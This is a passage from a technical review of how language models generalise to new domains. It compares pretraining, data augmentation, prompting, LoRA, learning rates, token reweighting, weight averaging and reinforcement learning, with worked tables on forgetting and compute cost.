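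A team can now use group DRO in ordinary training pipelines without much extra computation, which removes one practical objection to it. But its objective still covers only the sources in the training mixture.

The newer evidence on invariant methods is more limited. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) writes out the IRM objective for a model that generates text, treating different kinds of reasoning error as the domains. It uses the objective to explain why training on varied wrong answers might help on new domains. The explanation may be right, but the result doesn't test IRM because the objective wasn't used as the training loss.

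The recent work therefore strengthens the case for group DRO on known groups but doesn't change the earlier conclusion about unseen domains. A direct test would be fairly simple. A team could fine-tune copies of the same generative model on several labelled sources, using a different method for each copy: ordinary training, resampling, group DRO and an invariant method. They would then test each copy on a source that was not used for training or for choosing the settings.

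## How far do broader pretraining, more varied data and prompting go?

Changing the training objective has done little for unseen domains, and pretraining data seems to matter more. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared BERT and its relatives with older models, such as LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) that start from ready-made word vectors. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, an LSTM's score fell by more than 35% when the source of the text changed, while RoBERTa's rose slightly (RoBERTa is a successor to BERT). A BERT model trained for natural language inference on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

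Hendrycks and colleagues argue that higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because more accurate models don't always lose less performance on new domains. In their tests, larger BERT models lost as much as smaller ones, although Calderon and colleagues later found that larger fine-tuned models generally lost less. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data than BERT, was more robust in the Hendrycks tests. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was less robust, so a model compressed to save money also needs testing outside its training domain.

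The advantage of pretraining may not extend to noisy data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when part of the dataset was noisy.

Pretraining could reduce the drop in performance on new domains in two ways. It may produce features that are useful in any domain, such as features that track which words a negation applies to. Or it may cover the target domains, so that letters and airline reviews aren't new to the model. Both explanations predict small drops on ordinary text, because the web contains so much of it. Their predictions differ for domains that are rare in the pretraining data, where general features should still help but coverage can't.

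The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. The GloVe word vectors that some of the older models used were trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion. But GloVe stores only one vector per word, so it can't retain much of that text.

### The same problems in common and rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench*, first released in March 2026, comes close to separating the two explanations. Models must solve 80 short programming problems in five esoteric languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. GitHub has about 685,000 repositories tagged as Python, but only 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

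The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model scored above 11.2%, even with the documentation in the prompt, and the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter. Adding three solved examples raised the best score in each language by only 0.8 points on average. None of the programs written in Whitespace ran.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) weakens the case for coverage based on these results. It tested models as agents on four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times and reuse their work from earlier problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The "prompted" column shows GPT-5.4's best score across five prompting methods, three of which allowed up to five rounds of correction.

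| Language | Tagged repositories | GPT-5.4, prompted | GPT-5.4, agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 | 98.8 | 15.0 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 100 | 70.0 |

In the *EsoLang-Bench* results from March, the best agent had solved only 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems.

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, so they could use named variables and reusable functions. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program directly, but it failed. The model then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test.

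When Sharma and colleagues banned such generators, Opus solved 27 of 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. They report that the ban made almost no difference on Whitespace and Shakespeare. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python.

These results are hard to explain by coverage alone, because the models could program in languages they had probably seen very little of. However, their success in Brainfuck depended heavily on a language they knew well. Coverage may largely determine what a model can do on its first attempt, while more general skills determine how much it can improve with feedback.

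Rarity also fails to predict which languages are hardest. Sonnet did worst on Brainfuck, the most common of the four. Brainfuck is laborious to write, so even a model trained on plenty of it might make mistakes. Without such a model, the target drop is unknown. *EsoLang-Bench* argues that scarcity is the main cause of the low prompted scores, since models do well on much harder mathematics and on less common mainstream languages. It concedes that proving this would require an invented language, so that researchers could control how much of it each model sees in training.

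Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), a newer test, gives more evidence that models can work in a rare language. It gave 16 models the manual for a puzzle game with its own small assembly language. The game scores programs on speed, length and the number of processors they use, and players have spent a decade improving their solutions. The models found 133 new best trade-offs between these scores, on 18 of 55 puzzles, including three outright speed records. The players' leaderboard is public, so the models may have seen some of it in pretraining, but they can't have copied solutions that beat it.

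In both tests, the models could run their programs and get feedback on what went wrong. A sentiment classifier gets no such feedback on its answers, so these results are weaker evidence of how well a model would classify an unfamiliar kind of review.

### Continued pretraining on domain text

If a model's training data covers a domain poorly, a team can use continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next word but only in text from that domain. Gururangan and colleagues argued for this in *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020). The method needs text from the target domain but no labels, so it is a form of unsupervised domain adaptation.

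Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) tested further pretraining on Italian medical text in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*. They used six models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The extra text came to about 400 million words, including nearly two million anonymised hospital records. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 5,506 labelled examples of tasks such as finding the names of diseases and answering exam questions.

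Continued pretraining before fine-tuning helped only one of the six models, the instruction-tuned Gemma, which scored 2.6 points higher than with fine-tuning alone. The other five scored 5 to 21 points lower. Continued pretraining also took more GPU time, at 8 to 12 hours on three GPUs per model, compared with about two hours on one faster GPU for fine-tuning. The training settings may partly explain the result, because the researchers chose them by how well the model predicted the medical text rather than how well it later did the tasks.

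Ferrazzi and colleagues also tested the best model from each family on six medical datasets left out of fine-tuning. The table compares each model before and after adaptation. Gemma's adaptation combined continued pretraining with fine-tuning, while the other models had only fine-tuning. Before adaptation, the small models had four solved examples in the prompt and a filter that blocks badly formatted answers.

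| Model | Training datasets, before | Training datasets, after | Unseen datasets, before | Unseen datasets, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.3 | 59.0 | 24.1 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.8 | 63.9 | 33.2 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24.2 | 59.4 | 27.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted only | 54.7 | – | 61.7 | – |

The average gain was about 35 points on the training datasets and 7 on the unseen ones. After adaptation, all three small models beat the prompted 32-billion-parameter model on the datasets they had trained on, but trailed it by more than 20 points on the unseen ones.

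The comparison on unseen datasets somewhat favours the 32B model, which had four solved examples in its prompt while the small adapted models had none. The unseen datasets also cover only two of the five kinds of task, and one of these, question answering, is the only task where the 32B model beat the best small models on the training datasets. But these differences are unlikely to account for the whole gap. The unseen datasets were still Italian medical text, so fine-tuning carried over only weakly even within one field.

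### Data augmentation and counterfactual examples

A team without any target text can try to make its source data more varied through data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. Some methods change words at random and keep the label. Others make a targeted change, such as swapping gendered words, to break a known shortcut. A counterfactual example is a copy with a small edit that changes the correct label, such as replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in "the writing is wonderful".

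Suppose a team has labelled book reviews, half of them favourable, with three clues to the label. Two of the clues, exclamation marks and mentions of a sequel, are shortcuts. The third, "I finished it in one night", is a real sign that the reader liked the book. The team makes one copy of each review, using one of two methods. The first adds or removes an exclamation mark and keeps the label. The second rewrites the main statement of opinion and reverses the label, but leaves all three clues unchanged. The table shows how often each clue points to the correct label in the originals and copies combined.

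| Clue | Original reviews only | Exclamation mark changed | Opinion rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclamation mark | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Mention of a sequel | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| "I finished it in one night" | 90% | 90% | 50% |

Changing the exclamation mark removes only that shortcut. The mark predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in the originals but only 20% of the time in the copies, so the two cancel out. Each copy keeps the original's label and its mention of a sequel, so that mention is as predictive as before, and the model can rely on it more.

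Rewriting the opinion removes both shortcuts, even if the team doesn't know about them. This matters because annotators often leave shortcuts in a dataset by accident, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. But the same edit also makes the third clue useless, although it is a sensible one. The model learns to depend on the kinds of words the editors changed. If they usually changed adjectives, the model may learn little about other ways to complain.

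The edits can also introduce a new shortcut. If editors produce most of the unfavourable copies by inserting "not", the model may learn that "not" means a bad review. Something similar may have happened to BERT, which failed on passive sentences after McCoy and colleagues added examples to fix its reliance on word overlap.

Random edits and word swaps take almost no effort to make, while good counterfactuals need people or another language model to write them. Neither method adds real text from new domains. Collecting such text increases variety more directly, though the phishing study suggests that its benefit depends on the model.

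### Prompting and fine-tuning on equal terms

Calderon and colleagues found that prompted models lose less performance on new domains than fine-tuned ones, but their prompted models were much larger. In a fairer comparison in 2023, Mosbach and colleagues used the same model and the same examples for both methods, and found that the two generalised about equally well, with large variation between runs.

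Newer comparisons on equal terms are scarce. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, Raja and Vats (2025) tested three versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, with five labelled film reviews each. The models scored 49% to 54% when prompted, about the same as guessing, and 82% to 87% when fine-tuned. The fine-tuned scores are suspiciously high for five examples. The "out-of-distribution" test changed only the wording of the prompt, not the kind of review, so the study doesn't measure performance on new domains.

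The Italian study compares adaptation and prompting at equal model size, though not with equal numbers of examples. On datasets from which they had seen no examples, the adapted small models scored 4 to 12 points higher than the same models with prompting. The advantage of prompting in other studies may therefore come largely from the prompted models being larger. Small models may also be particularly bad at learning from a prompt.

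Whether a large prompted model outperforms a smaller trained one depends on the task. In *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025), a group of trained classifiers generalised better than large models prompted without examples. The large models applied too broad a definition of suspicious and flagged reasonable requests, while the classifiers had learned from human labels which requests to flag. Adding a few examples to the prompt narrowed the gap.

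In contrast, the training and test data in *AssayBench* (2026), a cell biology benchmark, differ so much that the researchers had trouble training any model to beat leading models prompted without examples. Including similar cases from the training data led to overfitting, and combining the answers of three large models worked best.

Written advice in a prompt can also be less useful than working tools. When Sharma and colleagues described the generator method to Sonnet, it still solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems. When they also supplied a small library of helper code, it solved 64. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved seven even with the library.

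Examples in a prompt add computation every time the model runs. In tests by Ferrazzi and colleagues, four examples increased running time by 53% on average. Fine-tuning took about two hours per model, so if fine-tuning and inference ran on the same GPU, the fine-tuned model would save that much time after about four hours of use. This leaves out the cost of labelling 5,506 examples, which could easily be the largest expense. Prompting a 32B model instead of a 1.7B one also takes roughly 19 times as much computation per token.

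### Switching between models as data change

Prompting and fine-tuning have different costs, so it may make sense to use them at different times. In *LLMs for Now, Fine-Tuning for Later*, an ACL workshop paper, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used five legal and biomedical datasets to compare a prompted large model with a compact model trained by active learning, in which experts label new examples in rounds and the model trains on them after each round. The prompted model did better when there were few labels, but the compact model overtook it as labels accumulated. After the data distribution drifted, the prompted model did better again.

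Lu and colleagues therefore proposed running both models, with an automatic switch that sends each case to whichever is currently performing better. On two mental-health datasets with simulated drift, the switch chose correctly 96% to 98% of the time, and the combined system beat either model alone. Real drift may be slower or harder to detect than simulated drift.

In this system, the large model handles inputs from the new distribution before any of them are labelled, and the compact model then adapts as experts label them. The team has to keep paying for those labels, and how much it saves depends on how often it can avoid running the large model. Combining models also had limited benefits in the fraud study. The large models recognised many of the attacks that the trained classifiers missed, but a simple voting rule for choosing between them helped only when the classifiers had trained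 on few labels.

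## Which cheap ways of fine-tuning keep performance on new domains?

Ferrazzi and colleagues' small medical models gained about five times as much on datasets they were trained on as on unseen ones. More varied labelled data might have narrowed that gap, but labels are expensive. Changing the fine-tuning method is cheaper. A team can train fewer parameters, take smaller update steps, give low-probability tokens less weight in the loss, average the new model weights with the old ones, or train the model on its own answers.

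Most tests of these methods measure retention, which differs from transfer to a new domain. Suppose a team fine-tunes a general chat model to label book reviews. Retention is how well the model can still write code or do arithmetic afterwards. Transfer is how much the training on book reviews improves its labels for airline reviews. If fine-tuning leaves a model unchanged, it has perfect retention and no transfer. But if the original model could already label airline reviews fairly well, a method that protects old abilities should protect that one too.

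### The memory that LoRA saves

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Because $B$ starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly as before. The rank $r$ is usually between 8 and 64. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, while at rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

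Training with Adam, the standard optimiser, requires storing each trainable parameter, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes each, these take up 16 bytes per trainable parameter. A frozen parameter takes up only two bytes, because it has no gradient or averages and can be stored at lower precision.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses this accounting for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the table applies it to one with 8 billion. The adapter sizes are based on *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, which gives 0.70 billion trainable parameters for Llama 3.1 8B at rank 256. Rank 16 needs a sixteenth of that, about 44 million.

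| Memory (GB) | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen weights | 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Trainable weights | 32 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Gradients | 32 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Adam's running averages | 64 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Total | 128 | 16.7 | 27.2 |

The budget leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training stores for each token. These grow with batch size and text length, and LoRA reduces them much less. When Biderman and colleagues measured peak memory on eight GPUs, LoRA reduced it by about 40% with small batches but only about 15% with larger ones.

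A team with several GPUs can also split the stored data between them. Across eight GPUs, the 128 GB needed for full fine-tuning comes to 16 GB per GPU, which fits easily on an 80 GB card. LoRA therefore matters most to a team with one GPU or a very large model.

LoRA reduces computation by less than a third. For one token and an $N \times N$ matrix, the forward pass takes $N^2$ multiplications. Passing the error back to the previous layer takes another $N^2$, and so does calculating the gradient of $W$. LoRA skips only the gradient of $W$, and its own two matrices add $6Nr$ multiplications. Thinking Machines use this count to compare the two methods:

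$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}$$

With $N = 4{,}096$, LoRA needs 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256, but it may not be faster. In tests by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning, although they used a standard library that they hadn't optimised. A team that rents GPUs by the hour may need fewer with LoRA, but not necessarily for less time.

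LoRA adapters also take little extra memory to store and run. At two bytes per number, the rank-16 adapter takes up about 90 MB, while a separate copy of the model takes up 16 GB. One server can hold a single copy of the original model and many adapters, such as one for each kind of review.

### What LoRA learns and what it keeps

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and on mathematics, either by continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens or by fine-tuning on at least about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. They measured the new skill on Python problems or school mathematics problems, and retention as the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. They did not measure transfer to unseen domains.

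| Training | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | Retention, full | Retention, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The skill scores are the best that each method reached, and the retention scores don't always come from the same checkpoint. All the LoRA scores are for rank 256 except the retention score of 50.9, which is for rank 64. At rank 64, LoRA's skill score was only 41.7 after four passes through the data, so it may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

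LoRA's advantage in retention was large for code and very small for mathematics. In continued pretraining on mathematics, full fine-tuning gained nine more points on the new skill than LoRA did and forgot almost no more. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics. Forgetting was mildest after training on the web pages about mathematics, which are mostly English sentences and so resemble the original pretraining text.

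Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning if it covers every layer and has enough capacity for the data. A rough calculation with their figures shows why LoRA fell behind in continued pretraining. A network can store about two bits per parameter, so a rank-256 adapter can hold about 1.4 billion bits. Text contains around one bit per token that the model can't already predict, so 20 billion tokens contain far more than the adapter can hold. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a rank-16 adapter could just about hold the information in the 73 million tokens of code questions and answers, but rank 16 did badly on them.

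The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, but didn't measure retention, which a high learning rate could reduce. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both fit the training data equally well, but can forget more at large learning rates.

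*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* traces most of LoRA's forgetting to what it calls intruder dimensions. Every weight matrix stretches some directions in its input more than others. LoRA can add strong new directions, which are the intruder dimensions, whereas full fine-tuning mostly keeps the old ones. When the researchers weakened the intruder dimensions after training, the model predicted ordinary text better and lost little of the new skill. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, because the researchers changed them directly.

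Models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA can still forget a lot. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial fall in earlier abilities and describes a penalty that recovers about four points. The penalty is stronger for changes that would harm those abilities more. Estimating the harm requires some data that represents the abilities, and broader data reduced forgetting further.

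Other researchers are trying to make LoRA learn as well as full fine-tuning. *LoFT* (Tastan et al., 2026) adjusts the optimiser so that the low-rank update follows the full fine-tuning update more closely, and reports a much smaller performance gap between the two methods. An adapter that learns like full fine-tuning may also forget as much, so retention needs to be tested separately.

### Smaller training steps

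Using a smaller learning rate requires no new method at all. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that much of the forgetting in earlier studies came from steps that were too large. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.)

Lin and colleagues' main dataset, MedCalc, has about 10,000 training examples. Each contains a patient note, a request to calculate something such as a risk score, and a worked solution. They trained for 20 passes through the data and kept the checkpoint that did best on MedCalc. They then tested it on following instructions, school mathematics and Python programming. They chose these general tests to cover abilities the model already had, so the results measure retention.

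The table shows averages over three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, at learning rates of one and five millionths. (For one of the models, the general score leaves out programming, because it was weak at it from the start.)

| Method | MedCalc, small rate | General, small rate | MedCalc, larger rate | General, larger rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
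| Penalty on weight changes | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| Fixed weights for whole examples | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Token-adaptive weights | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |
| Averaging with the original | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning scored 2.4 points lower on MedCalc with the smaller learning rate, but 31 points higher on the general tests. No other method in the table has a trade-off nearly as good. The smaller rate needs no extra memory, but it may need more passes through the data. One model reached its best MedCalc score only around the twelfth pass.

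The best learning rate depends on the task. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter code model on mathematics, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ was too low for the model to learn the task well. They give no rule for choosing the rate in advance.

The larger rate lowered scores less on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense than on mathematics and programming. Biderman and colleagues measured retention only with multiple-choice tests, so they may have underestimated how much both LoRA and full fine-tuning forget.

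The LoRA row probably understates LoRA's performance, because it uses the same learning rates as full fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher. One model's general score with LoRA was also 12.41 at both rates, even though its MedCalc score rose from 22 to 39, which suggests a problem with the run or the test.

Lin and colleagues also derived a bound on forgetting. Suppose fine-tuning must reduce the loss on the new data by a fixed amount $\Delta$. Under their assumptions, the loss on general text rises by at most

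$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. A smaller learning rate reduces only the second term. The first remains however small the steps are, so the bound leaves room for some forgetting at any learning rate. It is an upper limit, and it doesn't prove that the forgetting will happen.

A second result is that the largest safe step is inversely proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of hard tokens per example. A hard token is one that the model gives a low probability. Four times as many hard tokens would halve the safe step size. This fits the researchers' experiments on matching shopping searches to products. The larger learning rate worked about as well as the smaller one when the training answers contained only a label, but worse when they also contained reasoning.

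### Less weight on surprising tokens

If hard tokens cause much of the forgetting, a team could give them less weight in training. Lin and colleagues' method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), works as follows:

1. For each token in a batch of training answers, find the probability $p$ that the model gives it. Its loss is $\ell = -\ln p$.
2. Average the loss within each answer, and take the median of these averages over the batch. Call it $\tau$.
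3. Give each token the weight $w = e^{-\ell/\tau} = p^{1/\tau}$, or 0.01 if that is larger.
4. Multiply each token's loss by its weight, average the results and update the model. Treat the weights as constants when calculating the gradient.
5. Recalculate everything for the next batch.

The weights come from an optimisation problem that favours low-loss tokens but penalises putting all the weight on a few of them. The setting $\tau$ controls this balance.

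Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5, so the weight $w$ is $p^2$. The "push" in the table is the gradient on the correct token's score, which is $1-p$ in ordinary training and $w(1-p)$ in TALR.

| Probability of the token | Weight | Ordinary push | TALR push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

TALR hardly pushes on the least likely token, which ordinary training pushes on hardest. But learning from other tokens may also make this token more likely. If its probability rises to 20%, the push on it triples to 0.03, and at 50% the push reaches 0.13. With TALR, the model therefore tends to learn easy tokens first. In training on MedCalc, the share of tokens with a probability below 5% fell almost to zero by the second pass, so the model did eventually learn the hard ones.

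The danger is that hard tokens may be exactly what the team wants to teach. In one MedCalc solution, the model gave a low probability to the number in a conversion factor between drug doses, the sort of medical fact it lacked. At the small learning rate, TALR was not clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 3.3 points lower on MedCalc and 2.4 points higher on the general tests. At the larger rate, it scored 1.7 points lower on MedCalc and 12 points higher on the general tests. But ordinary fine-tuning at the small rate did almost as well on MedCalc as TALR at the larger rate, and scored 19 points higher on the general tests.

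TALR also depends heavily on $\tau$. With $\tau$ fixed at 1, one model scored 21.7% on MedCalc, compared with 58.3% under the median rule. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fixed value making the weights of hard tokens too small. This is puzzling, because the median loss is probably below 1 when most tokens are easy, and a smaller $\tau$ makes those weights even smaller.

In the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Lin and colleagues state that no method completely eliminates the trade-off. They tested only a few datasets and no very large models because they ran out of computing resources.

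Researchers disagree about which tokens should count less in fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) proposes ignoring the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead attributes forgetting to "confident conflicts", in which the model gives nearly all its probability to one word but the training answer contains another. It gives each token less weight the more certain the model's prediction is.

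If the model spreads its probability across several numbers for the conversion factor, the entropy method would let it learn the correct one, while TALR would reduce that number's effect on training. Both methods would reduce the effect of "therefore" in a solution if the word is unlikely only because the model would always write "so" there.

*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) instead gives hard tokens more weight, on the grounds that they show where the original model lacks domain knowledge. It applies this weighting to a teacher model, for which learning the domain may matter more than keeping old abilities.

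### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

A team that has already fine-tuned a model can move it part of the way back. If $\theta_0$ contains the original weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model is

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

This is the original model when $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned one when $\alpha = 1$. The method needs no further training, and running the averaged model takes no extra compute. With LoRA, averaging $W$ with $W + \gamma BA$ gives $W + \alpha\gamma BA$, so the team only has to reduce the adapter's scale.

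The idea became popular through work on images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced WiSE-FT in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2021). They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and averaged the resulting weights with those of the original CLIP. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on ImageNet. On five datasets with shifted images, such as sketches, it was 4 to 6 points higher than with earlier methods. These five datasets test transfer because the task stays the same while the kind of image changes. The related *Model Soups* (2022) averages several models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different settings.

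An average of two models can beat both. Suppose the loss along the line between them is $(\alpha-0.7)^2$ on the training domain and $(\alpha-0.4)^2$ on a new domain.

| Model | Loss, training domain | Loss, new domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Average ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuned ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Here, fine-tuning at first helped on both domains but went on too long. The model began fitting accidents of the training examples, which hurt it on both domains, and learning patterns that don't apply to the new domain, which hurt it further there. If fine-tuning had harmed performance on the new domain from the start, averaging would only have raised one score by lowering the other.

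Averaging also requires the loss to stay low between the two models, which isn't guaranteed. Some of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained lie in separate regions of low loss, and an average of two such models could be worse than either. A team using this method must also choose $\alpha$, and without data from the new domain it has to guess.

The results on language models are weaker. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, averaging at the larger learning rate raised the general score from 38.1 to 64.4 but lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8 to 40.1. Ordinary fine-tuning at the smaller rate beat both averaged scores, with 69.2 on the general tests and 53.4 on MedCalc. Averaging at the smaller rate lowered the MedCalc score by almost 34 points and raised the general score by less than four.

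These results include only one averaged model for each training run, so a different $\alpha$ might have done better. They also measure retention, not the transfer that made the method popular for images. The original CLIP could already recognise most of what was in ImageNet, but the original language models largely lacked the skill being trained, so going halfway back towards them is riskier.

### Training on the model's own answers

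In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers from another source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even when the model learns the new task equally well with both.

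They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and tested how well it kept its older abilities on six general benchmarks. Because the balance between learning and forgetting depends on the training settings, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and hardly changed the older abilities, but imitation reduced those abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

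They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers from the original ones. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they separate:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B. The original model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Both methods below eliminate the wrong answers.

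| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong | KL from the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Imitating an expert who always writes B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that this achieves a perfect score with the smallest possible divergence from the original model, if the reward only marks answers right or wrong and the model can represent the necessary distributions. Training on the expert's equally correct answers makes the model replace its usual answer with one it rarely writes.

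The theorem and the table use the KL divergence from the new model to the original. In the experiments, the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the other direction, from the original to the new model, on inputs from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, compared with 93% for the direction in the theorem and at most 58% for several measures of weight change. For language models it explained 71%. A team can calculate it without any data from the old tasks, so it is a convenient warning sign of forgetting.

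Two further experiments support the explanation:

- In the image experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels would change the model least, and trained it to imitate those. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.
- In the chemistry experiment, they tried a simpler form of reinforcement learning that uses only the model's correct answers. It retained about as much as the standard form, so penalising wrong answers isn't essential.

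This also explains why training on surprising tokens, which are those the model gives a low probability, does harm. A model's own answers contain few such tokens. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* reports that training on answers written by a language model damages other tasks less than training on the original reference answers, and links the benefit to the model-written answers containing fewer surprising tokens.

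Lin and colleagues list *RL's Razor* among studies whose severe forgetting may come partly from large learning rates. *RL's Razor* compares the best of many settings, which answers part of this objection, but only if those settings included learning rates small enough for supervised fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues also added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning and saw almost no benefit, but its weight was only 0.001, so it may have been too weak to test the theory.

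The argument is also weak for a simple classifier. If "favourable" is the only right answer to a review, reinforcement learning and imitation both have to move the model to that answer. On-policy training can preserve more only when a task has several correct responses, such as different solutions to a mathematics problem.

### What sampling costs

Reinforcement learning needs many answers per problem. In one experiment, Thinking Machines used 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, or about 320,000 answers in total.

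Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. If generating an answer takes one unit of computation, reinforcement learning with 32 answers per problem takes 32 units for generation and 96 for training, or 128 in all. Imitating one written solution of the same length takes three units, so reinforcement learning takes about 43 times as much computation for each pass through the problems. The gap is smaller if imitation needs more passes. Twenty passes, as on MedCalc, would take 60 units. Generation is slower than this count suggests, because the model writes one token at a time but can process a whole written solution at once.

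Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can take little memory. Thinking Machines estimate that the reward provides about one bit per answer, so 320,000 answers provide at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, and it learned as well as full fine-tuning in their reinforcement-learning experiments.

Reinforcement learning can also make labelling cheaper, since it needs only a way to check answers, not written solutions. But the model can't start learning if all its attempts fail. For example, a model that has never seen a conversion factor may not guess it in 32 attempts, whereas a single worked solution would show it.

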